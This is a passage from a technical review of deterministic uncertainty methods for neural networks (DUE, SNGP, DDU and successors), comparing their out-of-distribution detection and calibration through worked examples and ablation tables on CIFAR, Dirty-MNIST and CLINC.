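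The researchers then passed some cases to an imaginary expert, either at random or starting with the most uncertain, and measured the error on the rest. They passed on 10% of the cases in the standard version and 50% in a version where the test cases differ more from the training cases.

| Model | Standard: random | Standard: most uncertain | Shifted: random | Shifted: most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
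| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| Ensemble of five | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| Network with dropout at test time | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

DUE had the lowest error in every column. In the standard version, its uncertainty was also the most useful of the three, since deferring by uncertainty cut its error by 47%, compared with 33% for the ensemble. In the shifted version, deferring cut DUE's error by 36% and the dropout network's by 45%, so DUE's lead there came mostly from its more accurate predictions.

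Later evidence for choosing between the two designs is mixed. Wizgall and colleagues compared a variant of SNGP against deep kernel learning without spectral normalization. The SNGP variant's epistemic uncertainty correlated at 0.65 with the benchmark's reference value, compared with 0.38 for deep kernel learning. The models also have different output layers, so this result alone does not show that spectral normalization caused the difference. The comparison also did not include DUE.

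### Regression and other later uses

SNGP is simpler for regression with Gaussian noise, because the distribution of β is exactly Gaussian and the Laplace approximation is unnecessary. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) adapted SNGP in this way. P no longer includes the weights p_i(1 − p_i), so every example near a location reduces the variance there equally.

Razzaq and Zhao (2025), in *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics*, apply SNGP to wear in rolling-element bearings. Their model, PC-SNGP, predicts a degradation level from vibration signals. Its loss includes a penalty for departing from a physical model of fatigue, abrasion and lubrication, weighted against the rest of the loss according to how much the signals and the physical estimate vary. They trained it on four bearings from one dataset and tested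 it on two others without retraining. They report better accuracy than competing methods and well-calibrated uncertainty.

One design choice blurs what PC-SNGP's uncertainty means. For a target y, a mean m and a variance v, the data part of its loss is

½[log(2πv) + (y − m)²/v]

Here v is the variance of the Gaussian process, and the loss has no separate term for noise. If bearings with identical signals differ in wear by 0.2, the errors stay near 0.1 however many bearings the model is trained on, and v must stay near 0.01 to account for them. v then has to represent both noise and distance from the training data.

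The kernel amplitude matters in a classification problem from particle physics. In a circular accelerator such as the Large Hadron Collider, particles that start within a region called the dynamic aperture remain in orbit. Finding this region takes long simulations. El-Bachir, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction*, train a variant of SNGP to predict it, so that the uncertainty can direct new simulations to doubtful cases. Their model learns a separate prior variance for β in each class. These variances act as kernel amplitudes, and learning them also removes the need to tune a temperature, because dividing all the logits by T is the same as dividing the prior variance by T². They report calibrated uncertainty with much less computation than existing methods.

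*Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trained SNGP on images of white blood cells and of amyloid plaques, and found that it gave OOD images higher entropy than an ordinary network did.

The closest successor to DUE, presented in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), predicts thousands of quantities at once. It gives each output p, such as the temperature at one location, its own learned vector z_p. A residual network with spectral normalization maps the input and this vector together to a point in feature space. The covariance between two outputs at two inputs is the kernel value between the corresponding points, so related outputs can share information. Inducing points in the feature space keep the computation manageable, even with more than 10,000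 temperature series around the British coast.

They also measured how much the network and the constraint each contribute. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) on held-out data. In the first column, the kernel acts directly on the input and the output's vector.

| Dataset | No network | Unconstrained network | Network with spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity (EEG) | 1.153 | 4.109 | 0.814 |
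| Robot arm | −0.336 | 0.112 | −0.485 |
| Air temperature, random split | −1.554 | −1.401 | −1.564 |
| Air temperature, block split | −1.474 | −0.895 | −1.503 |
| Sea temperature | −0.420 | −0.400 | −0.439 |

On all five datasets, predictions were worse with an unconstrained network than with no network, and better with a spectrally normalized one. The improvement was clear for the robot arm but within the variation between runs for both air temperature tests.

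The best spectral norm limit was 1 for the robot arm and 0.005 for EEG. At 0.005, five residual blocks can change any distance by at most about 2.5%, so the network barely alters its input. The constraint may therefore have helped mainly by preventing overfitting, a known weakness of deep kernel learning. The held-out points came from the same recordings and regions as the training data, so the experiments do not test whether the model can detect OOD inputs.

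## DDU: Gaussian densities fitted after training

DUQ, SNGP and DUE replace the softmax output layer and train the network with the replacement in place. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) keeps the softmax layer and measures density in feature space after training. Mukhoti and colleagues posted the method in 2021 and published it in 2023. They wanted to find out whether the output layers of DUQ and SNGP mattered, or whether most of the benefit came from constraining the feature extractor.

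### The procedure

DDU starts with a residual network that has spectral normalization and an ordinary softmax output layer, and trains it on the usual classification loss. It replaces ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so differences between negative values survive. After training, DDU does the following:

1. Pass every training image through the feature extractor once and record its features z = h(x).
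2. For each class c, compute the share π_c of training images in the class, the mean μ_c of their features and the covariance matrix Σ_c.
3. For a new input, compute the feature density q(z) = Σ_c π_c·N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), where N(z; μ, Σ) is the Gaussian density at z.
4. Compute the entropy of the softmax probabilities, −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

The second step is Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA). It needs no gradient descent and no OOD data.

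A low feature density means high epistemic uncertainty, and the softmax output is then unreliable. If the density is high, the softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and is higher for more ambiguous inputs. Temperature scaling can recalibrate the softmax probabilities without changing the density.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the feature z is a single number, distributed as N(−2, 1) for class 1 and N(2, 1) for class 2, and the two classes are equally common. The best softmax layer then gives class 2 the probability 1/(1 + exp(−4z)), and the feature density is the average of the two Gaussian densities.

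| Feature z | Probability of class 2 | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 3.62 | above 0.9999 | 0.00 | 0.054 |
| 6 | above 0.9999 | 0.00 | 0.00007 |

The softmax layer is most confident at z = 6, where only the density shows that the input is far from both classes. At z = 0, the input fits both classes equally well, and the entropy is at its maximum.

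The density also dips at z = 0, to about a quarter of its value at z = 2. The density at z = 3.62 is the same as at z = 0, but an input there is only slightly unusual and clearly belongs to class 2, so density alone cannot separate an ambiguous input from an unusual one. If the class means were at −5 and 5, the density at 0 would be 0.0000015, and DDU would treat an ambiguous input there as OOD. Ambiguous training examples reduce this problem because they widen the Gaussians towards the gap between the classes.

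### How DDU differs from the Mahalanobis detector

Lee and colleagues had already fitted Gaussians to a classifier's features in 2018. They scored inputs by their Mahalanobis distance from class averages, using one covariance matrix for all classes. Their detector also slightly perturbed each input, combined scores from several layers and tuned the combination on held-out OOD data. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that it needed these additions because its features were unconstrained. DDU drops all three and gives each class its own covariance matrix.

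Separate covariance matrices matter when some classes vary more than others. Suppose two classes have variances of 1 and 9, and an input lies 3 units from both means. It is three standard deviations from the first class and one from the second. With a shared variance of 5, it appears to be 1.3 standard deviations from both.

For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using separate covariance matrices instead of a shared one raised the AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 0.829 to 0.913. SVHN was the only OOD dataset on which the shared matrix did better, and the difference was small (0.984 compared with 0.979), so the better choice depends somewhat on the OOD data.

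### The objective mismatch

The fitted Gaussians could also classify. Bayes' rule turns them into class probabilities, q(y | z) = π_y·N(z; μ_y, Σ_y)/q(z), which would make the softmax layer unnecessary. Mukhoti and colleagues keep it because a model that is good at describing features is generally not the best classifier. For any such model,

log q(y, z) = log q(y | z) + log q(z)

GDA maximises the average of the left-hand side over the training data. Classification requires only the first term on the right to be high, while density estimation requires only the second. Maximising their sum usually leaves each term lower than maximising it alone would. Mukhoti and colleagues call this the objective mismatch.

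The one-dimensional example has no mismatch because its classes are Gaussian. If 4% of the training labels are wrong, the mislabelled examples pull the class means in to −1.84 and 1.84 and raise the variances from 1 to 1.61. The table compares GDA with two models that are each fitted for one objective, a softmax layer for the probability and a mixture of two Gaussians, fitted without labels, for the density.

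| Quantity | Correct value | GDA | Single-objective model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of label 2 at z = 2 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Density at z = 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Density at z = 0 | 0.054 | 0.11 | 0.054 |

GDA is overconfident about the label and describes the density less accurately. DDU avoids the overconfidence but still uses GDA for the density. Mukhoti and colleagues accept the less accurate density because GDA is simple and needs no iterative fitting. In their toy problem, with three classes in the plane and 4% label noise, GDA's average loss as a density model was only slightly higher than that of the best mixture (4.76 compared with 4.71).

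The mismatch also appeared on CIFAR-10. Class probabilities from the Gaussians were almost as accurate as the softmax layer's (95.9% and 96.0%), but their ECE before any recalibration was higher (0.041 and 0.022).

### Why softmax entropy is inconsistent on unfamiliar inputs

Mukhoti and colleagues use deep ensembles to explain why softmax entropy took arbitrary values on images of clothing in their experiment with ambiguous digits. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction is the sum of its members' average entropy and the mutual information, which measures how much the members disagree and serves as the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty.

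Suppose an ensemble of two networks chooses between two classes. On an ambiguous digit, both networks give each class a probability of 0.5. On a coat, one network gives the first class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01.

| Input | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous digit | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Coat | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

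The ensemble detects that the coat is unfamiliar only because its members confidently predict different classes. Either network alone would give the coat a much lower entropy than the digit. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have the same entropy under the averaged prediction and one has higher mutual information, at least one member must give that input lower entropy than the other.

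The proof guarantees only one such member, so it does not show how often a single network ranks inputs wrongly. Thirty Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 produced very different entropy distributions on images of house numbers, which suggests that the problem is common. Softmax entropy still separated the two datasets with an average AUROC of 0.944, so it is useful despite being inconsistent.

The same sum explains why the entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction does well on standard benchmarks. CIFAR-10 contains few ambiguous images, so high entropy usually means that an image is unfamiliar. On data with many ambiguous inputs, high entropy can mean that an input is ambiguous or that it is unfamiliar.

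### Dirty-MNIST

Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST to test this harder case. They made ambiguous digits by blending a generative model's internal representations of two MNIST digits and decoding the result into an image. They then sampled several labels per image from the probabilities predicted by an ensemble of digit classifiers. Dirty-MNIST mixes these images with ordinary MNIST digits in equal numbers, giving 120,000 training images. FashionMNIST serves as the OOD data.

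With a spectrally normalized ResNet-18, feature density separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.999. Softmax entropy reached only 0.83 because ambiguous digits and clothing had overlapping entropies. Clear and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities, as DDU requires, so entropy was still needed to tell them apart. With LeNet and VGG-16, which have neither shortcuts nor spectral normalization, feature density reached only 0.71 and 0.89.

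Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment and found that feature density from a ResNet-18 reached 0.99 with or without spectral normalization. Spectral normalization seemed to weaken the aleatoric score, since softmax entropy separated clear from ambiguous digits with an AUROC of 0.97 in the ordinary network and 0.84 in the normalized one. Dirty-MNIST is therefore good evidence for using two scores, but weak evidence that feature density needs spectral normalization.

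Epistemic uncertainty should usually fall as training data accumulate, while aleatoric uncertainty should not. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this by training on 10%, 20% and 100% of CIFAR-10. The average log density of test images rose from −1,715 to −1,290 and then −325, while average softmax entropy showed no clear trend (0.32, 0.23 and 0.27). Part of the rise in density may come from better estimates of the covariance matrices, which are poor when each class has only a few hundred images.

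### Active learning

Active learning starts from a small labelled set, trains a model, asks an expert to label the inputs with the highest uncertainty, and repeats. Labelling an ambiguous input adds little, so active learning benefits from a score that responds only to epistemic uncertainty.

On ordinary MNIST, Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and added five at a time. The table gives the number of labels each method needed to reach 90% test accuracy.

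| Score used to choose images | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 245 |
| Entropy of an ensemble of three | 185 |
| DDU's feature density | 160 |
| Mutual information of an ensemble of three | 155 |

DDU nearly matched the best ensemble score with one trained network per round instead of three. On CIFAR-10, where the labelled set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, it again beat softmax entropy and was competitive with the ensemble.

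The gap widened when the pool of unlabelled images contained 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%. SNGP, DUQ and the feature density of an unconstrained VGG-16 also did much worse than DDU. DDU also beat the ensemble's entropy, but the ensemble's mutual information remained competitive. This result is the strongest practical argument for separating the two uncertainties, although a pool with 60 ambiguous images for every clear one is an extreme test.

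The starting digits in this experiment were all clear, so ambiguous digits should have had low density at first. DDU presumably used some of its early labels on them before its Gaussians covered that region. The experiment does not measure how many labels it used this way.

### The comparison on CIFAR

The main test of OOD detection used a Wide ResNet-28-10, with results averaged over 25 training runs. The table gives AUROCs, with the training set before the slash and the OOD set after it. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. The score for SNGP and the ensemble of five is the entropy of the averaged prediction.

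| Model | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 | did not converge | did not converge |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.830 |

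DDU had the highest AUROC of the single networks in every column and roughly matched the ensemble, except on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where it was well ahead of the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, DDU and the plain softmax network both had 96.0% accuracy, and the ensemble had 96.6%. With a ResNet-50, DDU's advantage was smaller. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DDU and the ensemble both had an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.938 for softmax entropy.

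DDU's lead over SNGP is less certain because Mukhoti and colleagues trained the SNGP models themselves. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Liu and colleagues reported 0.960 for SNGP, or 0.984 with the Dempster–Shafer score, so whether SNGP beats DDU's 0.979 depends on the score. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, they reported 0.902 for SNGP, lower than the 0.911 in Mukhoti and colleagues' runs.

Mukhoti and colleagues also fitted Gaussians to the features of a network trained with SNGP's output layer. Compared with the Gaussian process's score, the density score raised AUROC against SVHN from 0.940 to 0.965 but lowered AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 0.911 to 0.900. The density score worked better on features trained with an ordinary softmax layer.

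As Gillis and Trappenberg note, DDU shares SNGP's limit of covering only one trained solution.

DDU also extends to semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. Mukhoti and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class across all pixels, because features of the same class were much closer together than features of different classes, regardless of pixel location. On the Pascal VOC 2012 dataset, DDU scored better than test-time dropout and an ensemble of three at distinguishing correctly from incorrectly labelled pixels. In one example where the network mislabelled a large patch, the density was low across the whole patch, whereas softmax entropy was high only along its edges.

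### Putting the density into the prediction

DDU outputs its density separately from the class probabilities, so an OOD input can still receive a probability of 0.99. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024) uses the density to change the prediction. Its method, DAEDL, is a form of evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter α_k per class. The predicted probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum means more evidence.

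DAEDL fits Gaussians to the features in the same way as DDU. It rescales the log density of a new input to a number s between 0 and 1, where 0 is the lowest log density of any training example and 1 the highest. It then sets

α_k = exp(s · m_k)

where m_k is the logit of class k. The predicted probabilities are those of a softmax with its logits multiplied by s. With logits of 6 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.998 at s = 1, 0.77 at s = 0.2 and 0.5 at s = 0. The sum of the parameters falls from 404 to 4.3 and then 2.

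The least typical training example defines s = 0, so one corrupted training image with an extremely low density could let the model keep much of its confidence on OOD inputs. Yoon and Kim also prove that DAEDL's uncertainty rises with the mean distance from the training data, under conditions they call mild. Liu and colleagues define distance awareness the same way, so the theorem has the same flaw as their definition for inputs that lie between classes.

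With a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, DAEDL reached 91.1% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for the original evidential method. It also improved detection of SVHN images, raising AUPR from 79.1 to 85.5. AUPR is based on precision and recall and is not comparable with AUROC. The study compared DAEDL mainly with other evidential methods and not with DDU, so it does not show whether using the density in the prediction works better than reporting it separately.

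*Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) keeps spectral normalization but replaces the Dirichlet with a more flexible distribution and has no density term. It uses Dirty-MNIST as a benchmark. *GEM-FI* (2026) criticises DAEDL for fitting the density offline, where it cannot influence training. The objective mismatch is an argument for keeping density fitting separate from training, since a feature extractor trained for both classification and density estimation would have to compromise between them.

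Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, also train the classifier and the density model separately, but derive the formula that combines them. They regard the density terms in DDU and DAEDL as ad hoc. In a small region around an input x, the expected number of training examples with label k is proportional to n·q(x)·p(k | x), where n is the size of the training set, so they set

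α_k = α⁰_k + n · q(x) · p(k | x)

where α⁰_k is a starting value. In the one-dimensional example, with 1,000 training examples and starting values of 1:

| Feature z | Evidence from the data | Probability of class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.995 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

The inputs at 0 and 6 get nearly the same class probabilities, but the amount of evidence shows that the first is ambiguous and the second unfamiliar. The scale of this evidence is partly arbitrary, however, because measuring z in units half as large would halve the density and therefore the evidence. With hundreds of features, such a change would have an enormous effect.

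Other recent work applies DDU's density step to new kinds of data. *OCCUQ* (2025) fits one Gaussian per class to the features of small cells in three-dimensional space to estimate uncertainty about what occupies each cell. *Confidence-Filtered Relevance (CFR)* (2025) fits them to a transformer's representations of satellite images and describes DDU as a post hoc method. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) treats DDU as a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. These narrower descriptions of DDU include only the density fit, not the constraint on the feature extractor.

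## Tests with and without the constraint

DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU each constrain the feature extractor and also replace the softmax score with one that depends on distance or density. Their advantage over a plain network therefore doesn't show which change helped. Removing DUQ's gradient penalty made little difference on clothing images but a large difference on CIFAR-10, so the constraint's effect may depend on the data.

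Researchers separate the two effects by ablation, training versions of a method with one part missing. The gain from adding the constraint must exceed the variation between training runs to show that the constraint helps. Mukhoti and colleagues make the stronger claim that feature density needs a constrained feature extractor. That claim fails if an unconstrained network's feature densities detect out-of-distribution inputs well.

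### SNGP with each part removed

Liu and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 in four versions: a plain network, one with only spectral normalization, one with only a Gaussian process output layer, and one with both, which is SNGP. They did the same with BERT on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a chatbot. CLINC has 150 training sentences for each of 150 kinds of request, plus 1,500 requests that fit none of these kinds and serve as OOD inputs. The table gives the AUROC and its spread over ten training runs. On the image datasets, the score is always the largest softmax probability.

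| Version | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CLINC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.946 ± 0.005 | 0.893 ± 0.001 | 0.799 ± 0.020 | 0.795 ± 0.001 | 0.897 ± 0.01 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.945 ± 0.005 | 0.894 ± 0.002 | 0.798 ± 0.023 | 0.793 ± 0.003 | 0.922 ± 0.02 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.964 ± 0.006 | 0.902 ± 0.002 | 0.835 ± 0.021 | 0.797 ± 0.001 | 0.941 ± 0.01 |
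| Both (SNGP) | 0.960 ± 0.004 | 0.902 ± 0.003 | 0.846 ± 0.019 | 0.798 ± 0.001 | 0.969 ± 0.01 |

On images, nearly all the improvement in AUROC came from the Gaussian process layer. By itself, it raised the AUROC by 0.018, 0.009 and 0.036 in the first three columns, more than the spread each time. Spectral normalization by itself never changed the AUROC by more than 0.002. Adding it to the Gaussian process layer changed the AUROC by −0.004, 0, +0.011 and +0.001, never more than the spread. Even the gain of 0.011 could easily be chance, because the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.009 if the spreads are standard deviations.

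On CLINC, adding spectral normalization to the model with a Gaussian process layer raised the AUROC by 0.028, nearly three times the spread. This is the clearest gain from the constraint in the SNGP experiments, but it probably did not come from making BERT bi-Lipschitz, because the constraint applied to only one dense layer near the output. The version with only the Gaussian process layer had an ECE of 0.075, compared with 0.024 for the plain network and 0.014 for SNGP. Constraining that one dense layer may have helped by making the Gaussian process easier to fit rather than by preserving distances between sentences.

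Spectral normalization raised the AUROC of the Gaussian process version from 0.654 to 0.672 on genetic sequences from bacteria. Both values are low, and this network had no shortcut connections, so it did not meet the theory's conditions either.

Liu and colleagues also combined the Gaussian process layer with DUQ's gradient penalty, because DUQ's output layer is hard to train with many classes. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN this version reached 0.939, compared with 0.964 for the Gaussian process layer without any constraint. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN it reached 0.777, lower even than the plain network's score.

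Calibration follows a similar pattern. On CIFAR-100, the ECE was 0.107 for the plain network, 0.111 with spectral normalization, 0.034 with the Gaussian process layer and 0.030 with both. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the values were 0.032, 0.079, 0.017 and 0.013 in the same order. On ImageNet, spectral normalization more than doubled the plain network's calibration error but reduced that of the Gaussian process version by 0.004, which exceeds the reported spread of 0.001.

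### DDU with and without shortcuts

Mukhoti and colleagues ran a similar test on DDU. They trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 and a VGG-16, which has no shortcuts, each with and without spectral normalization. The table gives the AUROC of the feature density, averaged over 25 training runs.

| Network | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet |
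|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.875 | 0.781 |
| Wide ResNet, spectral normalization | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| VGG-16 | 0.893 | 0.866 | 0.868 | 0.757 | 0.743 |
| VGG-16, spectral normalization | 0.896 | 0.864 | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

For the Wide ResNet, spectral normalization improved detection in four of the five columns, each time by more than the reported spread, though two of the gains were only 0.004 and 0.005. The largest gain, 0.050 on CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet, matters more because without spectral normalization the density did worse there than the same network's softmax entropy (0.781 compared with 0.815). In the other four columns, the unconstrained network's density beat its softmax entropy. Feature density therefore doesn't strictly need spectral normalization, although on some data it works much better with it.

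Spectral normalization also raised the AUROC of softmax entropy, which doesn't measure distance from the training data, from 0.774 to 0.854 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. Liu and colleagues found no such effect for the largest softmax probability on the same pair of datasets. They used a looser limit, c = 6 instead of 3, and a different training recipe, so the effect seems to depend on such details.

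For the VGG-16, spectral normalization changed the AUROC by less than 0.004 in every column. It lowered the AUROC by about 0.002 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and against Tiny ImageNet, slightly more than the spread. The other changes were about as large as the spread or smaller. The theory predicts little benefit here, because the network has no shortcuts. The VGG's feature density also did worse than the entropy of an ensemble of five VGGs in every column.

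Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts may account for most of DDU's success. This is plausible because a residual block loses information only if its layers learn to cancel it exactly, and ordinary training does little to encourage this when the information is irrelevant to the labels. On CIFAR-10, Smith and colleagues found that their networks preserved coarse differences between images equally well with no limit on the spectral norm, which fits this explanation.

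The comparison between the two architectures is weak evidence for the effect of shortcuts, however. The VGG-16 was also less accurate than the Wide ResNet, at 93.6% compared with 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 73.5% compared with 80.3% on CIFAR-100. Its softmax entropy was also a worse detector, although softmax entropy does not measure distances between features. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, switching from softmax entropy to feature density raised the VGG's score more (0.858 to 0.893) than the unconstrained Wide ResNet's (0.944 to 0.961), so the VGG's features still held useful information about distance. A cleaner test would remove the shortcuts from one architecture and change nothing else.

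### Removing the shortcuts from one architecture

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, ran this test on DUE and on the Natural Posterior Network (NatPN). NatPN fits a density to the features with a normalizing flow, a network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one, and then converts the density into an amount of evidence for its prediction. Charpentier et al. compared three versions of each feature extractor: without shortcuts, with shortcuts, and with both shortcuts and spectral normalization. The best spectral norm limits on validation data were 4 for DUE and 5 for NatPN, so the proof for residual blocks does not apply to the versions trained with them.

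In a two-dimensional toy problem, the network without shortcuts collapsed one dimension. Shortcuts prevented this, and a network with both shortcuts and a loose spectral norm limit behaved like one with shortcuts only. Charpentier and colleagues therefore credit most of the protection against collapse to the shortcuts. On real images, the constraints improved detection on the easier tasks, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of tissue images.

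They also tried a decoder that reconstructs the input from the features, another proposed remedy for collapse. In the toy problem, the features still collapsed from two dimensions to one. On CIFAR images the decoder didn't improve detection, and its reconstructions lacked detail.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs or classifying them

Networks with shortcuts and spectral normalization had worse OOD generalization than less constrained networks, meaning that they were less accurate on altered inputs that still belonged to their training classes. For the MNIST networks, Charpentier and colleagues altered the digits by setting one of the three colour channels to zero, which coloured them. The proposed explanation is that a constrained network has to keep features such as colour, which don't help with the task and can cause errors in the output layer.

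Suppose a digit's strokes cover 100 pixels, each with the value 1 in all three channels. Setting one channel to zero colours the digit and moves the image a distance of 10. Under the bi-Lipschitz condition, a feature extractor with a lower constant of 0.5 must then place the coloured digit's features at least 5 away from those of the original. This separation is useful if the model should flag coloured digits as unfamiliar, but it is a handicap if the model should recognise the digit regardless of colour.

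The loss isn't inevitable. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, SNGP was about as accurate as the plain network on corrupted test images, scoring 79.3% against 79.0% on CIFAR-10 and 55.3% against 55.0% on CIFAR-100. Their limit of c = 6 was loose, so it probably forced the network to keep little that it would otherwise have discarded.

### Training, pre-training and architecture

Charpentier and colleagues also varied how they trained the feature extractor and the uncertainty output. Giving the two parts different learning rates improved both NatPN and DUE on CIFAR-100, but training the output on a frozen feature extractor did not. NatPN's epistemic score reached an average AUROC of 0.639 over five OOD datasets when both parts trained together, and 0.535 when the feature extractor was frozen. Resetting the last layer before this stage raised the two figures to 0.690 and 0.619. DUE scored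 about 0.75 either way.

These averages overstate NatPN's performance because one of the five OOD datasets consists of house numbers with pixel values 255 times too large, which both versions detected perfectly. Without that dataset, NatPN's averages fall to 0.549 with joint training and to 0.419, below chance, with a frozen feature extractor. Photographs of faces usually received lower uncertainty scores than CIFAR-100's test images, with an AUROC of 0.289 even after joint training.

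This result doesn't necessarily count against DDU, even though DDU also fits its density to a frozen feature extractor. DDU fits simple Gaussians to the features, while NatPN has to train a normalizing flow, which is much harder in many dimensions. Replacing a simple flow with a more flexible one raised NatPN's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.510 to 0.729. How well the density fits the features can therefore matter far more than spectral normalization did in DDU's ablations.

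Pre-training also had a large effect. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-100, averaged over the same five OOD datasets, for a ResNet-50 with different pre-training data. The NatPN figures are for its epistemic score.

| Pre-training data | NatPN | DUE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.858 | 0.800 |
| 10% of CIFAR-100 | 0.785 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-100 with strong noise | 0.735 | 0.749 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.769 | 0.817 |
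| ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.902 |

Pre-training on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised the AUROC by 0.122 for NatPN and 0.085 for DUE. These gains are larger than any that spectral normalization produced for SNGP or DDU's feature density. NatPN did better with no pre-training than with CIFAR-100 pre-training, so more pre-training isn't always better.

Larger networks also improved detection. With ImageNet pre-training, replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised the AUROC from 0.818 to 0.891 for NatPN and from 0.880 to 0.902 for DUE. Newer architectures, EfficientNetV2 and the transformer Swin, raised accuracy by about four more points but barely changed detection. The choice of kernel for DUE's Gaussian process made little difference, with AUROCs between 0.757 and 0.762 across five kernels.

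These results concern DUE and NatPN, and the comparison of constraints appears only in plots, so they don't establish whether the constraint helps SNGP or DDU. They do suggest that, on a fixed budget, a better pre-trained feature extractor would help more than a distance constraint.

### Limiting how far a layer can shrink distances

Spectral normalization relies on shortcuts to keep distances from shrinking. Venkataramanan and Denzler (2025), in *Distance-informed Neural Processes*, limit the smallest singular value of each weight matrix as well as the largest, so that the method can work without shortcuts. Their model is a neural process, which receives a set of labelled examples as extra input and bases each prediction on them. The closer an example's features are to those of the new input, the more weight it gets. Training adds this penalty, weighted by a factor β:

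Σ_l [max(0, λ_1 − σ_min)² + max(0, σ_max − λ_2)²]

Here σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of layer l's weight matrix. With λ_1 = 0.1 and λ_2 = 1, a layer with singular values between 0.1 and 1 adds nothing, while one with singular values ranging from 0.02 to 1.5 adds 0.0064 + 0.25.

A VGG-16 was trained on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of regularization and tested against CIFAR-100. The detection scores are AUPR, not AUROC, averaged over ten runs.

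| Regularization | Accuracy | ECE | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.08% | 0.042 | 87.85 |
| Two-sided gradient penalty | 90.90% | 0.032 | 88.92 |
| Orthogonal weight matrices | 90.96% | 0.034 | 88.64 |
| Limit on the largest singular value | 91.42% | 0.015 | 89.73 |
| Limits on both | 91.97% | 0.011 | 90.58 |

Limiting both the largest and smallest singular values gave the best detection and calibration, and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. But limiting the largest accounts for 1.88 of the 2.73 points gained in AUPR. That limit does nothing to prevent collapse in a network without shortcuts, so most of the improvement probably has another cause, perhaps a regularizing effect that makes distances between features less erratic. DDU's feature density gained almost nothing from spectral normalization in a VGG-16, which suggests that the benefit also depends on the output layer.

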